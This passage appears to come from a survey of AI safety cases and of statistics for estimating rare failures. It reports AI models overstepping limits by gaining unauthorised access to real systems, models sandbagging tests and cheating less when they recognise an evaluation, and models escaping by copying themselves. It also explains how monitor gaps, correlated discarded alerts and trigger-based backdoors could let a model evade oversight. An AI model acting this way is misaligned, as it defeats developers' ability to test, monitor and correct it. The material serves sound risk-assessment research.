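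DeepMind also left the setting vague, writing of "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products that billions of people use. A bound on harm from use by a few research teams would be of little use in judging the risk from a model that helps to maintain Android.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether the case had informed the decision to release Gemini 2.5. The model card (a short public document about a model) cited the case and said that an experimental version had not reached DeepMind's alert threshold, but the company's safety framework, published later, called its approach to misalignment exploratory. The answer affects how harshly to judge the case, because the reviewers applied standards suited to a deployment decision, which a good research paper could fail. But if the case did inform the release,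 outsiders had no way of knowing which results would have stopped it.

None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and may have lacked evidence that would have answered some of their objections. They also consider most of the gaps typical of the field.

### Why inability arguments expire

DeepMind expected its case to cover immediate successors of the model within about four months. Even that might be optimistic, because the company was working to give its models many of the abilities that the case said were missing. An agent is more useful if it understands its surroundings, plans creatively and can work out what other people believe, but these skills also contribute to stealth. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

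Testing also becomes harder as models improve. Balesni and colleagues expected arguments that a model is incapable of a behaviour to weaken as models took on more complex tasks, which are harder to imitate in a test, and as they became capable of sandbagging, or failing tests on purpose. Once a model can sandbag, a failed test is no longer good evidence of inability.

Google still relies on inability when deciding whether to release less capable models. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels as an acceptable risk, because the model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. One level covers stealth and situational awareness, and a model reaches it when Google can't rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Google must then periodically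 assess the remaining risk, and may consider the model's propensities, its capabilities and the company's defences.

So the developer has to rely on safeguards and alignment instead of the model's inability, and needs prevalence estimates as well as worst-case evidence. Google can accept the misalignment risk of such a model if safeguards have reduced it far enough, or if the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make significant harm a real risk. The second option lets Google rely on alignment without relying on safeguards, which Balesni and colleagues thought unjustified in 2024. Google requires a full safety case only at higher levels, when models have substantially accelerated AI research or could automate it.

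A low propensity for a behaviour in one model is weak support for releasing the next, because propensity can change between models. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports notably more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. It attributes the sabotage seen in the tests largely to models playing along with scenarios they recognised as fictional and pursuing goals so hard that they overstepped implicit limits. The role-play might disappear in real work, but the excessive pursuit of goals probably wouldn't, and it appeared to grow with capability.

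In practice, developers now combine the arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then makes claims about alignment and safeguards. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists monitoring and prevention among its measures.

Combining arguments raises new problems, as two of the people behind the DeepMind review found when they helped to rework the case for a fictional company. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants to use an AI agent to write the robots' code. They withdrew the assumption about oversight that they had inherited from DeepMind and developed a separate argument about checking the code. That raised questions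 about how quickly people could respond to a detected problem and whether the agent's capabilities might grow during the period the case covered. They also had to consider code in robots already in customers' factories, which turning off the agent would not fix.

### Evidence from how a model was made

So far the evidence has come almost entirely from finished models, which Feakins and colleagues argue is a mistake. They say that many safety cases for advanced AI consider only deployment or treat development in limited detail, whereas safety engineers build a case from the start of a system's design until its retirement. They compare AI with aviation, where aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and test flights without crashes are only part of the evidence.

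For an AI model, the earlier decisions include what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. The external reviewers argued similarly about DeepMind that testing a system capable of severe harm isn't enough to justify deploying it without evidence about the process and organisation that produced it.

If a developer had good reason to expect that its training process would not produce a scheming model, it would depend less on having tested the right situations. That evidence is missing, and it is hard to get because AI researchers mostly don't understand how design choices lead to failures as well as aircraft engineers do. To argue from training in the way Balesni and colleagues describe, a developer would need to have examined most of the features of training that could plausibly lead to scheming.

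Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on a training method that cut the measured risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They treat this work as an implicit argument for risk reduction. It is useful evidence from development, but both figures are rates from particular tests.

### Is high assurance realistic?

Some safety researchers hope that companies will make *high-assurance* safety cases, which would show that even a very powerful model is extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe. There are good reasons to doubt that any company will manage this soon.

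Suppose a company sets a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe by scheming. Its reviewers initially put the chance that the model schemes at 20%, and unusually good evidence from testing and training lowers this to 4%. To meet the limit, the company must still show that its safeguards would fail against a scheming model no more than 2.5% of the time. If the evidence about alignment proved worthless, the estimate would return to 20% and the safeguards could fail no more than 0.5% of the time. In this invented example, the reviewers think there is a 96% chance that the model isn't scheming, but they still can't approve it without very strong evidence about safeguards that nobody has tried against a real scheming model of that ability.

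If the company used earlier AI systems to speed up the missing research, it would need to be confident that those systems hadn't sabotaged the work. It would also need to prevent the most capable governments from stealing the model. A company that stopped for several years to do all this would probably fall behind its competitors, and its managers might argue that the world would be more dangerous if less careful companies took the lead.

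The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises a related objection, arguing that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risk throughout a system's life is what a safety case is for. Safety engineers have long worried about "paper safety", in which a case merely approves what a company has already decided. Barrett and colleagues see this danger growing as companies hurry and use AI to write more of their documents. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain a case, challenge it and predict what would follow if part of it failed. Barrett and colleagues have devised tests for this but have not yet tried them out.

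The best reply to the pessimists is that established industries don't demand near-certainty either. A nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radiological spill. British safety regulation requires operators to reduce risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable*, which means they may stop once the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They document the remaining risk, and a named *risk owner* decides whether to accept it. An AI company could do the same without first proving that catastrophe is almost impossible. Its safety case would also show which assumptions are weakest, as DeepMind's did for its reviewers.

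This is a good reason to write safety cases, but it doesn't show that companies can reach high assurance. The rule of reasonable practicability also works less well for AI than for nuclear power, because a company that can't tell whether the remaining risk is 0.1% or 5% can't tell whether a safeguard that would delay release by a year is disproportionate. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would appear to carry infinite severity, and they rely on the same rule to keep this from forbidding every deployment. They want regulators and users to help decide how much risk to tolerate. If the company decides alone, the risk owner works for the business that profits from the release.

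## Can a failure rate be estimated when tests never show the failure?

Suppose the office agent completes 3,000 test tasks without destroying a database. This result puts an upper bound on its failure rate, because a high rate would probably have produced at least one failure, but the rate could still be above zero.

### The rule of three

If the agent fails each task independently with probability p, the chance that n tasks in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

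(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n test tasks without destroying a database, the 95% upper bound on its rate of doing so is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. At any higher rate, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000, which still allows up to 10,000 destroyed databases in a year of 10 million tasks.

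| Clean tasks | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures at that rate in 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| 1.5 billion | 1 in 500 million | 0.02 |

The last row is the failure rate at which the offline backups break even. At 10 million tasks a year, the agent would have to work for 150 years without a failure to show that its failure rate is that low.

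Public safety benchmarks belong near the top of the table. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with no harmful outputs in 520 prompts could still produce them at a rate of 1 in 174. The largest of the eight test suites it reviews has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score would lower that bound to 1 in 701. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. These suites are large enough to catch a model that fails 1% of the time, which takes only 299 prompts.

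### What the bound depends on

The rule of three holds only if the tests are independent. If the 3,000 tasks are really 30 scenarios run 100 times each, and the agent does much the same thing every time, the test provides little more evidence than 30 tasks would, and the bound is closer to 1 in 10. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines documents from several developers, one from each, that report zero or near-zero results. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. These counts can't go straight into the formula. A reported 0% with no denominator is even less useful, since it might mean no failures in 20 trials or a few failures in several thousand, rounded down.

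The test tasks must also come from the same distribution as real tasks. Developers can approximate this by sampling from real traffic, but customers may later ask for different things. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous multi-step task within a set number of attempts. It warns against treating the bounds as unconditional safety claims, because they rest on assumptions that the audits don't test, including assumptions about how well results carry over to a new setting.

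Finally, the grader must catch every failure. If it recognises only half of them, 3,000 apparently clean tasks support a bound of 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 1,000. If it checks the live database but never the backups, the tests set no bound on how often the AI destroys backups.

A developer that has seen some kinds of failure may still worry about kinds it has not seen. The *Good–Turing* method estimates the chance that the next session contains a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 1,000 sessions turned up 12 kinds of failure and 5 of those appeared only once, the estimate is 5 in 1,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) derives an upper bound on this chance that holds no matter when the testers decide to stop. On a set of recorded agent sessions, it was tighter than two bounds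 based on Good–Turing. A developer could use the bound to decide when to stop looking for new kinds of failure, but it doesn't measure how bad the next new kind would be.

### A billion hours

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. Aviation's target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could show that a program met a target like this.

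If an engineer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure the engineer can give only even odds on another 1,000. To give even odds on a billion hours, the engineer would have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

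An engineer's prior opinion of a program can help if there is good evidence for it. But if the engineer tests the program for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it will probably run for a million, nearly all of that confidence must have been there before the test. A good track record doesn't justify that much confidence either. If a team's last 10 projects all met the target, and we know nothing else, the estimated chance that the next one will is 11/12. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining several kinds of evidence would help somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

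Two features of software make its failure rate even harder to estimate. First, software fails on particular combinations of events, so there may be no equivalent of putting twice the normal load on a bridge to learn something about how it will behave under the normal load. Second, a fix can introduce a new fault, so after correcting a failure, a developer has to run the program for a long time again before trusting it as much as before.

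Littlewood and Strigini did not expect better statistics to solve this, because there was too little evidence. They discussed, as one alternative, designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need ultra-reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not allow anyone to claim a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, however good it seemed. Offline backups also reduce the need for ultra-reliable software.

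Computing has since become much cheaper, so a developer can now simulate an enormous number of tasks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that this had moved the limits, but said that doubts about the simulator and the grader then matter more than the number of tests. If there is a 1% chance that the grader can't recognise a destroyed database, three billion clean simulated tasks can't make the developer 99.9% sure of anything about destroyed databases. They also denied that they had set a fixed numerical ceiling on what anyone can show, as some readers believed they had. What can be shown depends on the system and the evidence available.

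### Forecasting from near misses

A language model samples its replies at random, so a query it refuses once may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the behaviour in question. One refused query can have a much higher elicitation probability than another, even though a pass-or-fail test gives both the same result. Elicitation probability therefore gives testers a continuous scale that ordinary software lacks.

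Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues write Qp(n) for the elicitation probability that only 1 in n queries reaches. With 1,000 test queries, a developer can estimate Qp(100) and, roughly, Qp(1,000). Deployment might involve 100,000 queries, so the method extrapolates to Qp(100,000).

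1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, extend it to a fraction of 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their maximum follows the Gumbel family, which makes the tail of this plot nearly straight.

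Suppose that the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 1 million (10^−6), and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000 (10^−4). Going from 100 queries to 1,000 then shrinks the exponent from −6 to −4, a factor of 1.5. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase, to −2.67 at 10,000 queries and −1.78 at 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore about 1 in 60, even though no test query had a probability above about 1 in 10,000.

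The method has three outputs:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The forecast is Qp(n), or 1 in 60 for the 100,000 queries above.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In the example, about 1 query in 10,000 exceeds 1 in 460, the value that the line gives at that point.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour when each of n queries gets one reply. It can be high even if no single query is dangerous, since 100,000 queries at 1 in 100,000 each give a 63% chance.

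The same fitted line gives both worst-query risk, which is close to worst-case evidence, and behaviour frequency, which is a prevalence estimate. Both describe only the population the test queries came from. In the misuse experiments, a version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The forecasts therefore apply to people trying to extract such information, not to ordinary customers.

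Jones and colleagues tested worst-query forecasts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their worst-query settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

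Underestimates matter most because they give developers false reassurance. A simpler *log-normal* baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated worst-query risk 72% of the time. The method did better but still underestimated it 34% of the time.

Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but ignores other ways of saying the same thing. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 different sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned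 answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. A developer would most want a forecast when no test instruction had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. In those cases, the errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline.

These results are dated. They come from 2024 models answering single questions, and the tail may have a different shape for an agent that works for hours with tools. The longest forecasts also covered only about three orders of magnitude. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and predicting the temperature further down. The comparison is good partly because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly, which shallow readings wouldn't reveal.

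### Making the failure common

Testers can also make a failure more common on purpose and then correct the estimate to match real use. Suppose engineers suspect that the office agent might destroy a database when the disk is full, and the disk is full in 1 of every 100,000 real tasks. They run 1,000 test tasks, half of them with a full disk, and the agent destroys 20 databases, all when the disk is full. Full disks were 50,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/50,000 of a failure. The estimated rate is 20 ÷ 50,000 ÷ 1,000, or 4 in 10 million tasks.

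This method, called *importance sampling*, takes failures from the stress test and weights them using a measurement of ordinary use, much like multiplying a by q for the log-falsifying agent. It can turn worst-case evidence into a prevalence estimate with far fewer tests than random sampling would need. However, the estimate of 4 in 10 million covers only one suspected failure, so it isn't an upper bound on all failures. Only 500 of the tasks had room on the disk, and seeing no failures in those 500 can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 200.

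Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the idea to the randomness in a model's replies. They altered the internal activations of five small open models to make them less likely to refuse, collected harmful replies from the altered versions, and weighted each reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. The resulting estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

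The brute-force results are a good argument for sampling more than one reply to each request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the StrongREJECT requests when only its most likely reply to each was counted, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when 10,000 replies to each were sampled. For another model, Phi-4, an innocent paraphrase of one request raised the probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 1 million to 19%. A very precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the failure rate when another user words the same request differently.

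*Logit path extrapolation*, a method from 2026, also uses a less safe version of the model. At each step in a reply, researchers blend the scores that the two models give to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). They start near the unsafe version, where harmful replies are common, and measure how the rate falls as they move towards the original. The logarithm of the rate falls in a roughly straight line, so they extend the line to the original model. They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, by taking harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times and sorting those it would accept at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would not. This took up to 30 times fewer rollouts (complete sampled replies) than ordinary sampling, and the method also beat importance sampling. The saving applies to sorting requests, which is easier than measuring each rate accurately.

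A commenter objected that the twin may fail in a different way from the original. Suppose the unsafe twin often calls users "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon", while the original says "numbskull" once in a million replies and "buffoon" once in 100,000. As the blend approaches the original, researchers would see "numbskull" become rarer and predict one insult per million replies, when the true rate is about 11 per million. The commenter suggested limiting how much the blend can raise any token's probability above the original's. The example is hypothetical, but the objection seems right. It is most worrying for a model that misbehaves strategically, because a twin that has only lost its tendency to refuse might not show that behaviour at all.

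Testers can also estimate the rate of a rare failure in stages. A 1 in 1 million event might consist of six steps, each of which happens 1 time in 10 once the previous one has happened. Testers can estimate each of those rates with a modest sample, then multiply them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to find prompts that make models produce extremely long replies. They started with artificial prompts and moved towards ones that produced longer and longer output. The method needed no access to the models' internals, so it also worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimated rates varied a lot with how the researchers generated the prompts, and the researchers describe the rates as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". Such rates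 can help to compare two models on the same prompts, but a company can't use them to estimate how often its customers will get an extremely long reply.

### Estimating a failure nobody can find

Importance sampling and staged searches usually give an estimate of zero if testers can't find any input that causes the failure. The Alignment Research Center wants methods that work even then, by looking for structure inside the model. Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. Researchers can calculate this without seeing the catastrophe. But if the features tend to occur together, the true probability could be vastly higher.

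Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the general problem *low probability estimation*. They tested methods on tiny language models of one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a randomly chosen token, standing in for a catastrophe, would be the model's top prediction on random text. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 billion, by running about 4 billion samples, then allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

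One method split each run's internal activations into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, treating the two as independent. This turned 65,000 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. The method did better than random sampling, but importance sampling did better than both.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the recombination method tends to overestimate rare events because the two parts aren't independent. The paper's new method, a staged search through the activations, was more accurate on two of the three small models and about as accurate on the third. But when underestimates were penalised heavily, the recombination method could score better because it erred high. This suggests that a developer might reasonably prefer an estimator that errs high when deciding whether to release a dangerous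 system, but perhaps not when deciding which alarms to investigate.

### Where extrapolation breaks down

All these methods extract more information from each test than the rule of three does, but only by adding an assumption, such as that the line stays straight or that an unsafe twin fails like the original. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, and they did not study what happens when this is false. If a new kind of customer starts using the system, a forecast could be far too low, even if the line fitted well.

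Attackers deliberately change the distribution of queries. An attacker who found the query with a 1 in 60 chance of success in the example above could send it 180 times and have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An adaptive attacker would also keep rewriting the query, and might end up with one that random sampling would never have produced. Jones and colleagues note that testers who optimise queries can make the opposite error, since they may find failures too rare ever to come up in practice.

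Failure rates are even harder to estimate for a model that waits for a trigger. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that privately checks whether it is 2032 yet and behaves perfectly until then. Test queries from before 2032 might all have elicitation probabilities near zero, leaving nothing in the tail to extrapolate from. Testers could forge newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and realise it was being tested.

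Hilton hopes testers won't need a perfect forgery. They could randomise the details they can't predict, such as who is president, so that at least a tiny fraction of the forgeries would convince the model. They could then use the model's internals to estimate how often the trigger would fire. The Alignment Research Center adds that quite a rough estimate could be enough. A model only pretending to be safe will occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested, so its probability of catastrophe should be much higher than a safe model's, even if both are tiny.

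An audience member asked Hilton why the probability of failure on an ordinary distribution should be evidence about an adversarial one. He replied that any kind of adversarial training faces the same difficulty, since someone has to think of plausible situations, but said this might not be a very good answer. Testers still have to choose a distribution that contains the trigger, though this is easier than finding the exact trigger. So far, researchers have tried these internal methods only on very small models.

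## What evidence have developers used to release or withhold models?

Developers must make decisions about much larger models, mostly without numerical estimates of the models' rarest failures. Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026 shows in detail how one company does this. Its misalignment section covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, as of 15 July 2026.

Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could help cause a catastrophe, not counting honest mistakes. For example, the model might sabotage safety research, hide a backdoor in code for future models to use, or copy itself to computers outside the company. The log-falsifying agent would matter only if its false logs contributed to something like sabotaged research.

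### Three kinds of misalignment

In Anthropic's terms, misalignment is *known* if the company has reason to think it exists, and *unknown* otherwise. Unknown misalignment is *pervasive* if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is *context-dependent* if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic treats the risk from each kind as a product:

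risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

It judges these factors in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | Expected harm | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has observed it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated together with the harm | Low, with less confidence | Likely |

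The formula is true by definition, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so the argument depends entirely on the evidence for each factor.

For known misalignment, developers have mostly used records of what models have done. Anthropic argues that its models misbehaved because they were trying too hard to finish their tasks, and that none of the cases was catastrophic. It can't argue that misbehavior is improbable, because it has already seen it happen. Transcripts are good evidence for a claim like Anthropic's because people can read them and see what the model was doing. They are weaker evidence about deliberately poor work, which Anthropic concedes is hard to detect.

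Anthropic gives four arguments that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

- It trained earlier models in similar ways and has not seen severe pervasive misalignment in them. This is an argument from observed frequency.
- It has deliberately trained models to be misaligned, and their bad behaviour was not subtle. These experiments are stress tests of Anthropic's ability to notice a problem. The company became less confident in this argument after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.
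- It thinks a model would be very unlikely to misbehave in deployment without showing similar behaviour in training. This is an argument about how the company made the model, of the kind that Feakins and colleagues wanted to see more often.
- Its alignment assessment gave the models many opportunities to misbehave, and Anthropic thinks evidence of severe misalignment would have appeared.

The alignment assessment combines stress tests with measured rates, and a model that recognises the tests could distort both. Anthropic believes its process is robust to this, but one of its experiments, described by Mowshowitz, gives reason for some caution. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward by any means, and it often cheated on impossible coding tasks. It cheated much less when they described the task as an evaluation for cheating, and its written reasoning often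 explained that not cheating was the way to do well on the evaluation. Before this training, the same description hardly changed the model's cheating rate. When nothing in the setting suggested a grader, the trained model still looked fairly well aligned.

A developer who had run only the openly labelled test would have measured a low rate and could have released a model that cheats. The experiment also shows why context-dependent misalignment is harder to rule out than pervasive misalignment. Anthropic's arguments about it resemble the four above but are weaker, because earlier models may never have been in the relevant conditions and alignment tests may never have included them. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough. This claim is about ability, so it needs worst-case evidence.

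Mowshowitz considers the arguments about context-dependent misalignment weak and mostly an appeal to experience. He also questions how much safer context-dependent misalignment is than pervasive misalignment, because the context might be "you are confident you are not in training and not in an eval". A model misaligned in that context could misbehave in most of its real work and still pass every test.

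### The premise about covert capabilities

Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate them and limit the harm they do. Its evidence is that the models did badly in tests of disguising their actions, misbehaving selectively, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and reasoning without writing it down. As with DeepMind's claim about stealth, these results are weak evidence if the models were sandbagging.

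Much of the other evidence depends on this premise. Years of clean transcripts are reassuring only if a misaligned model would have left signs in them. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this premise were false. One limitation it lists for the assessment is that the model may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

Suppose reviewers assume that a model lacks strong covert capabilities. They estimate a 1% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment, a 10% chance that it would lead to a catastrophe if nobody intervened, and a 50% chance that safeguards fail, for an overall risk of 0.05%. If the model did have such capabilities, its clean record would be much weaker evidence against misalignment and the monitors would catch less. The reviewers might then raise the chance of misalignment to 5% and the chance that safeguards fail to 90%, for an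 overall risk of 0.45%. If they thought there was a 20% chance that the model had these capabilities, the combined risk would be 0.13%, and about 70% of it would come from the possibility that the model has them.

These figures are all invented, but they show why measuring the rate of known misbehaviour more precisely would barely improve this assessment. Reviewers with limited time would learn more by trying to disprove the premise about covert capabilities.

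The remaining claims depend more on judgement. Anthropic says its eight pathways are sufficient for assessing the risk. It also says the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low, because doing so undetected would be difficult and few people would want to. Mowshowitz objects that a company can't infer much about unexpected dangers from its defences against eight dangers it has thought about. He compares this to testing a model on examples it saw in training.

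### How many attempts would the monitors see?

For most harms from known or context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic relies on catching the model before it succeeds. It argues that a model trying to cause a catastrophe would probably make many attempts, that many of those would take place where Anthropic monitors, that the monitors would probably detect at least one, and that people would then be able to prevent the harm.

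Judging Anthropic's monitoring requires a prevalence estimate, or at least a catch rate, as well as a search for the worst attack. According to Mowshowitz, one AI monitor reads all responses with extended reasoning from the most common agent setups, but only 5% of those from other traffic that shows signs of tool use. Suppose a misaligned model acted only in that other traffic, and the monitor recognised half of the attempts it read. The monitor would have a 2.5% chance of catching a single attempt. If the attempts were independent, it would have a 22% chance of catching at least one of 10 and a 92% chance of catching at least one of 100.

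The monitors are therefore much better evidence against a long campaign of sabotage than against a single disastrous action. Anthropic argues separately that for irreversible threats, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, it expects to detect the attempt and limit the damage before a catastrophe follows. Mowshowitz denies that Anthropic could reliably limit the damage once a model like Model 2 had escaped. A catch rate averaged over many attempts wouldn't settle that disagreement, because one successful escape might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

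A second stage of monitoring discards false alarms so that people have less to read. It cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. Staff then review about 50 records of agent activity a week. A model that kept misbehaving would probably still get caught if the discarded true positives were a random selection, but if they had something in common, the model could use that to avoid detection every time.

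The monitoring has some predictable gaps and simple off switches. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses, they did not mention these. That is mildly reassuring, though a model planning to use a weakness would have a good reason not to mention it. A METR employee who attacked the monitoring found several new vulnerabilities, but none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

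### From "very low" to "low"

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic based its argument about sabotage on experience with earlier models, training incentives and the results of an alignment assessment. By August, it had put the claim about covert capabilities first and raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had become less certain of them. It raised the rating because a few real cases had made its assumptions look less reliable, not because it had measured a higher rate of dangerous behaviour.

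It was reasonable to use the incidents as an existence proof. In three of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, and Anthropic found out only when it searched old transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed a fourth case. The incidents don't show how often models would attempt something catastrophic. But if Anthropic took months to notice them, there is less reason to assume that it would notice serious misbehaviour.

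Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which Anthropic had described in earlier system cards. The incidents were therefore new evidence about oversight and what known misalignment could lead to, more than evidence of a new kind of misalignment.

Mowshowitz thinks "low" is the lowest rating Anthropic could justify, and he leans toward "medium". He argues that the company's own claims already ruled out "very low", since it rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. As far as Mowshowitz can tell, the ratings have no strict definitions. Numerical definitions would make it easier to judge who is right.

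Anthropic had faced a milder version of the same problem in April, when it published a risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported rare misaligned actions but judged that they did not significantly raise the risk of serious harm. It assessed alignment separately from monitoring and security, then considered each risk pathway. This separation matters because the seriousness of a rare misaligned action can depend on whether the safeguards contain it or it defeats them.

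To support the April judgement, Anthropic needed evidence that misaligned actions were rare and that its safeguards would contain one if it occurred. The cybersecurity incidents that came to light that summer weakened the evidence about safeguards, even though misaligned actions were still rare.

### What METR could check

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the first pilot in 2025. For that pilot, Anthropic (2025) showed METR and an internal stress-testing team the passages it had removed from the public version and asked both whether the removals were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarises Anthropic's claim that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic also claimed that this would hold for future models within a stated scope.

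Extending a rating to future models is risky if the rating depends on a measured propensity. A developer would need limits on how much the new models could differ from the rated ones, and tests to detect when a model exceeded those limits. DeepMind's inability argument raised a similar concern.

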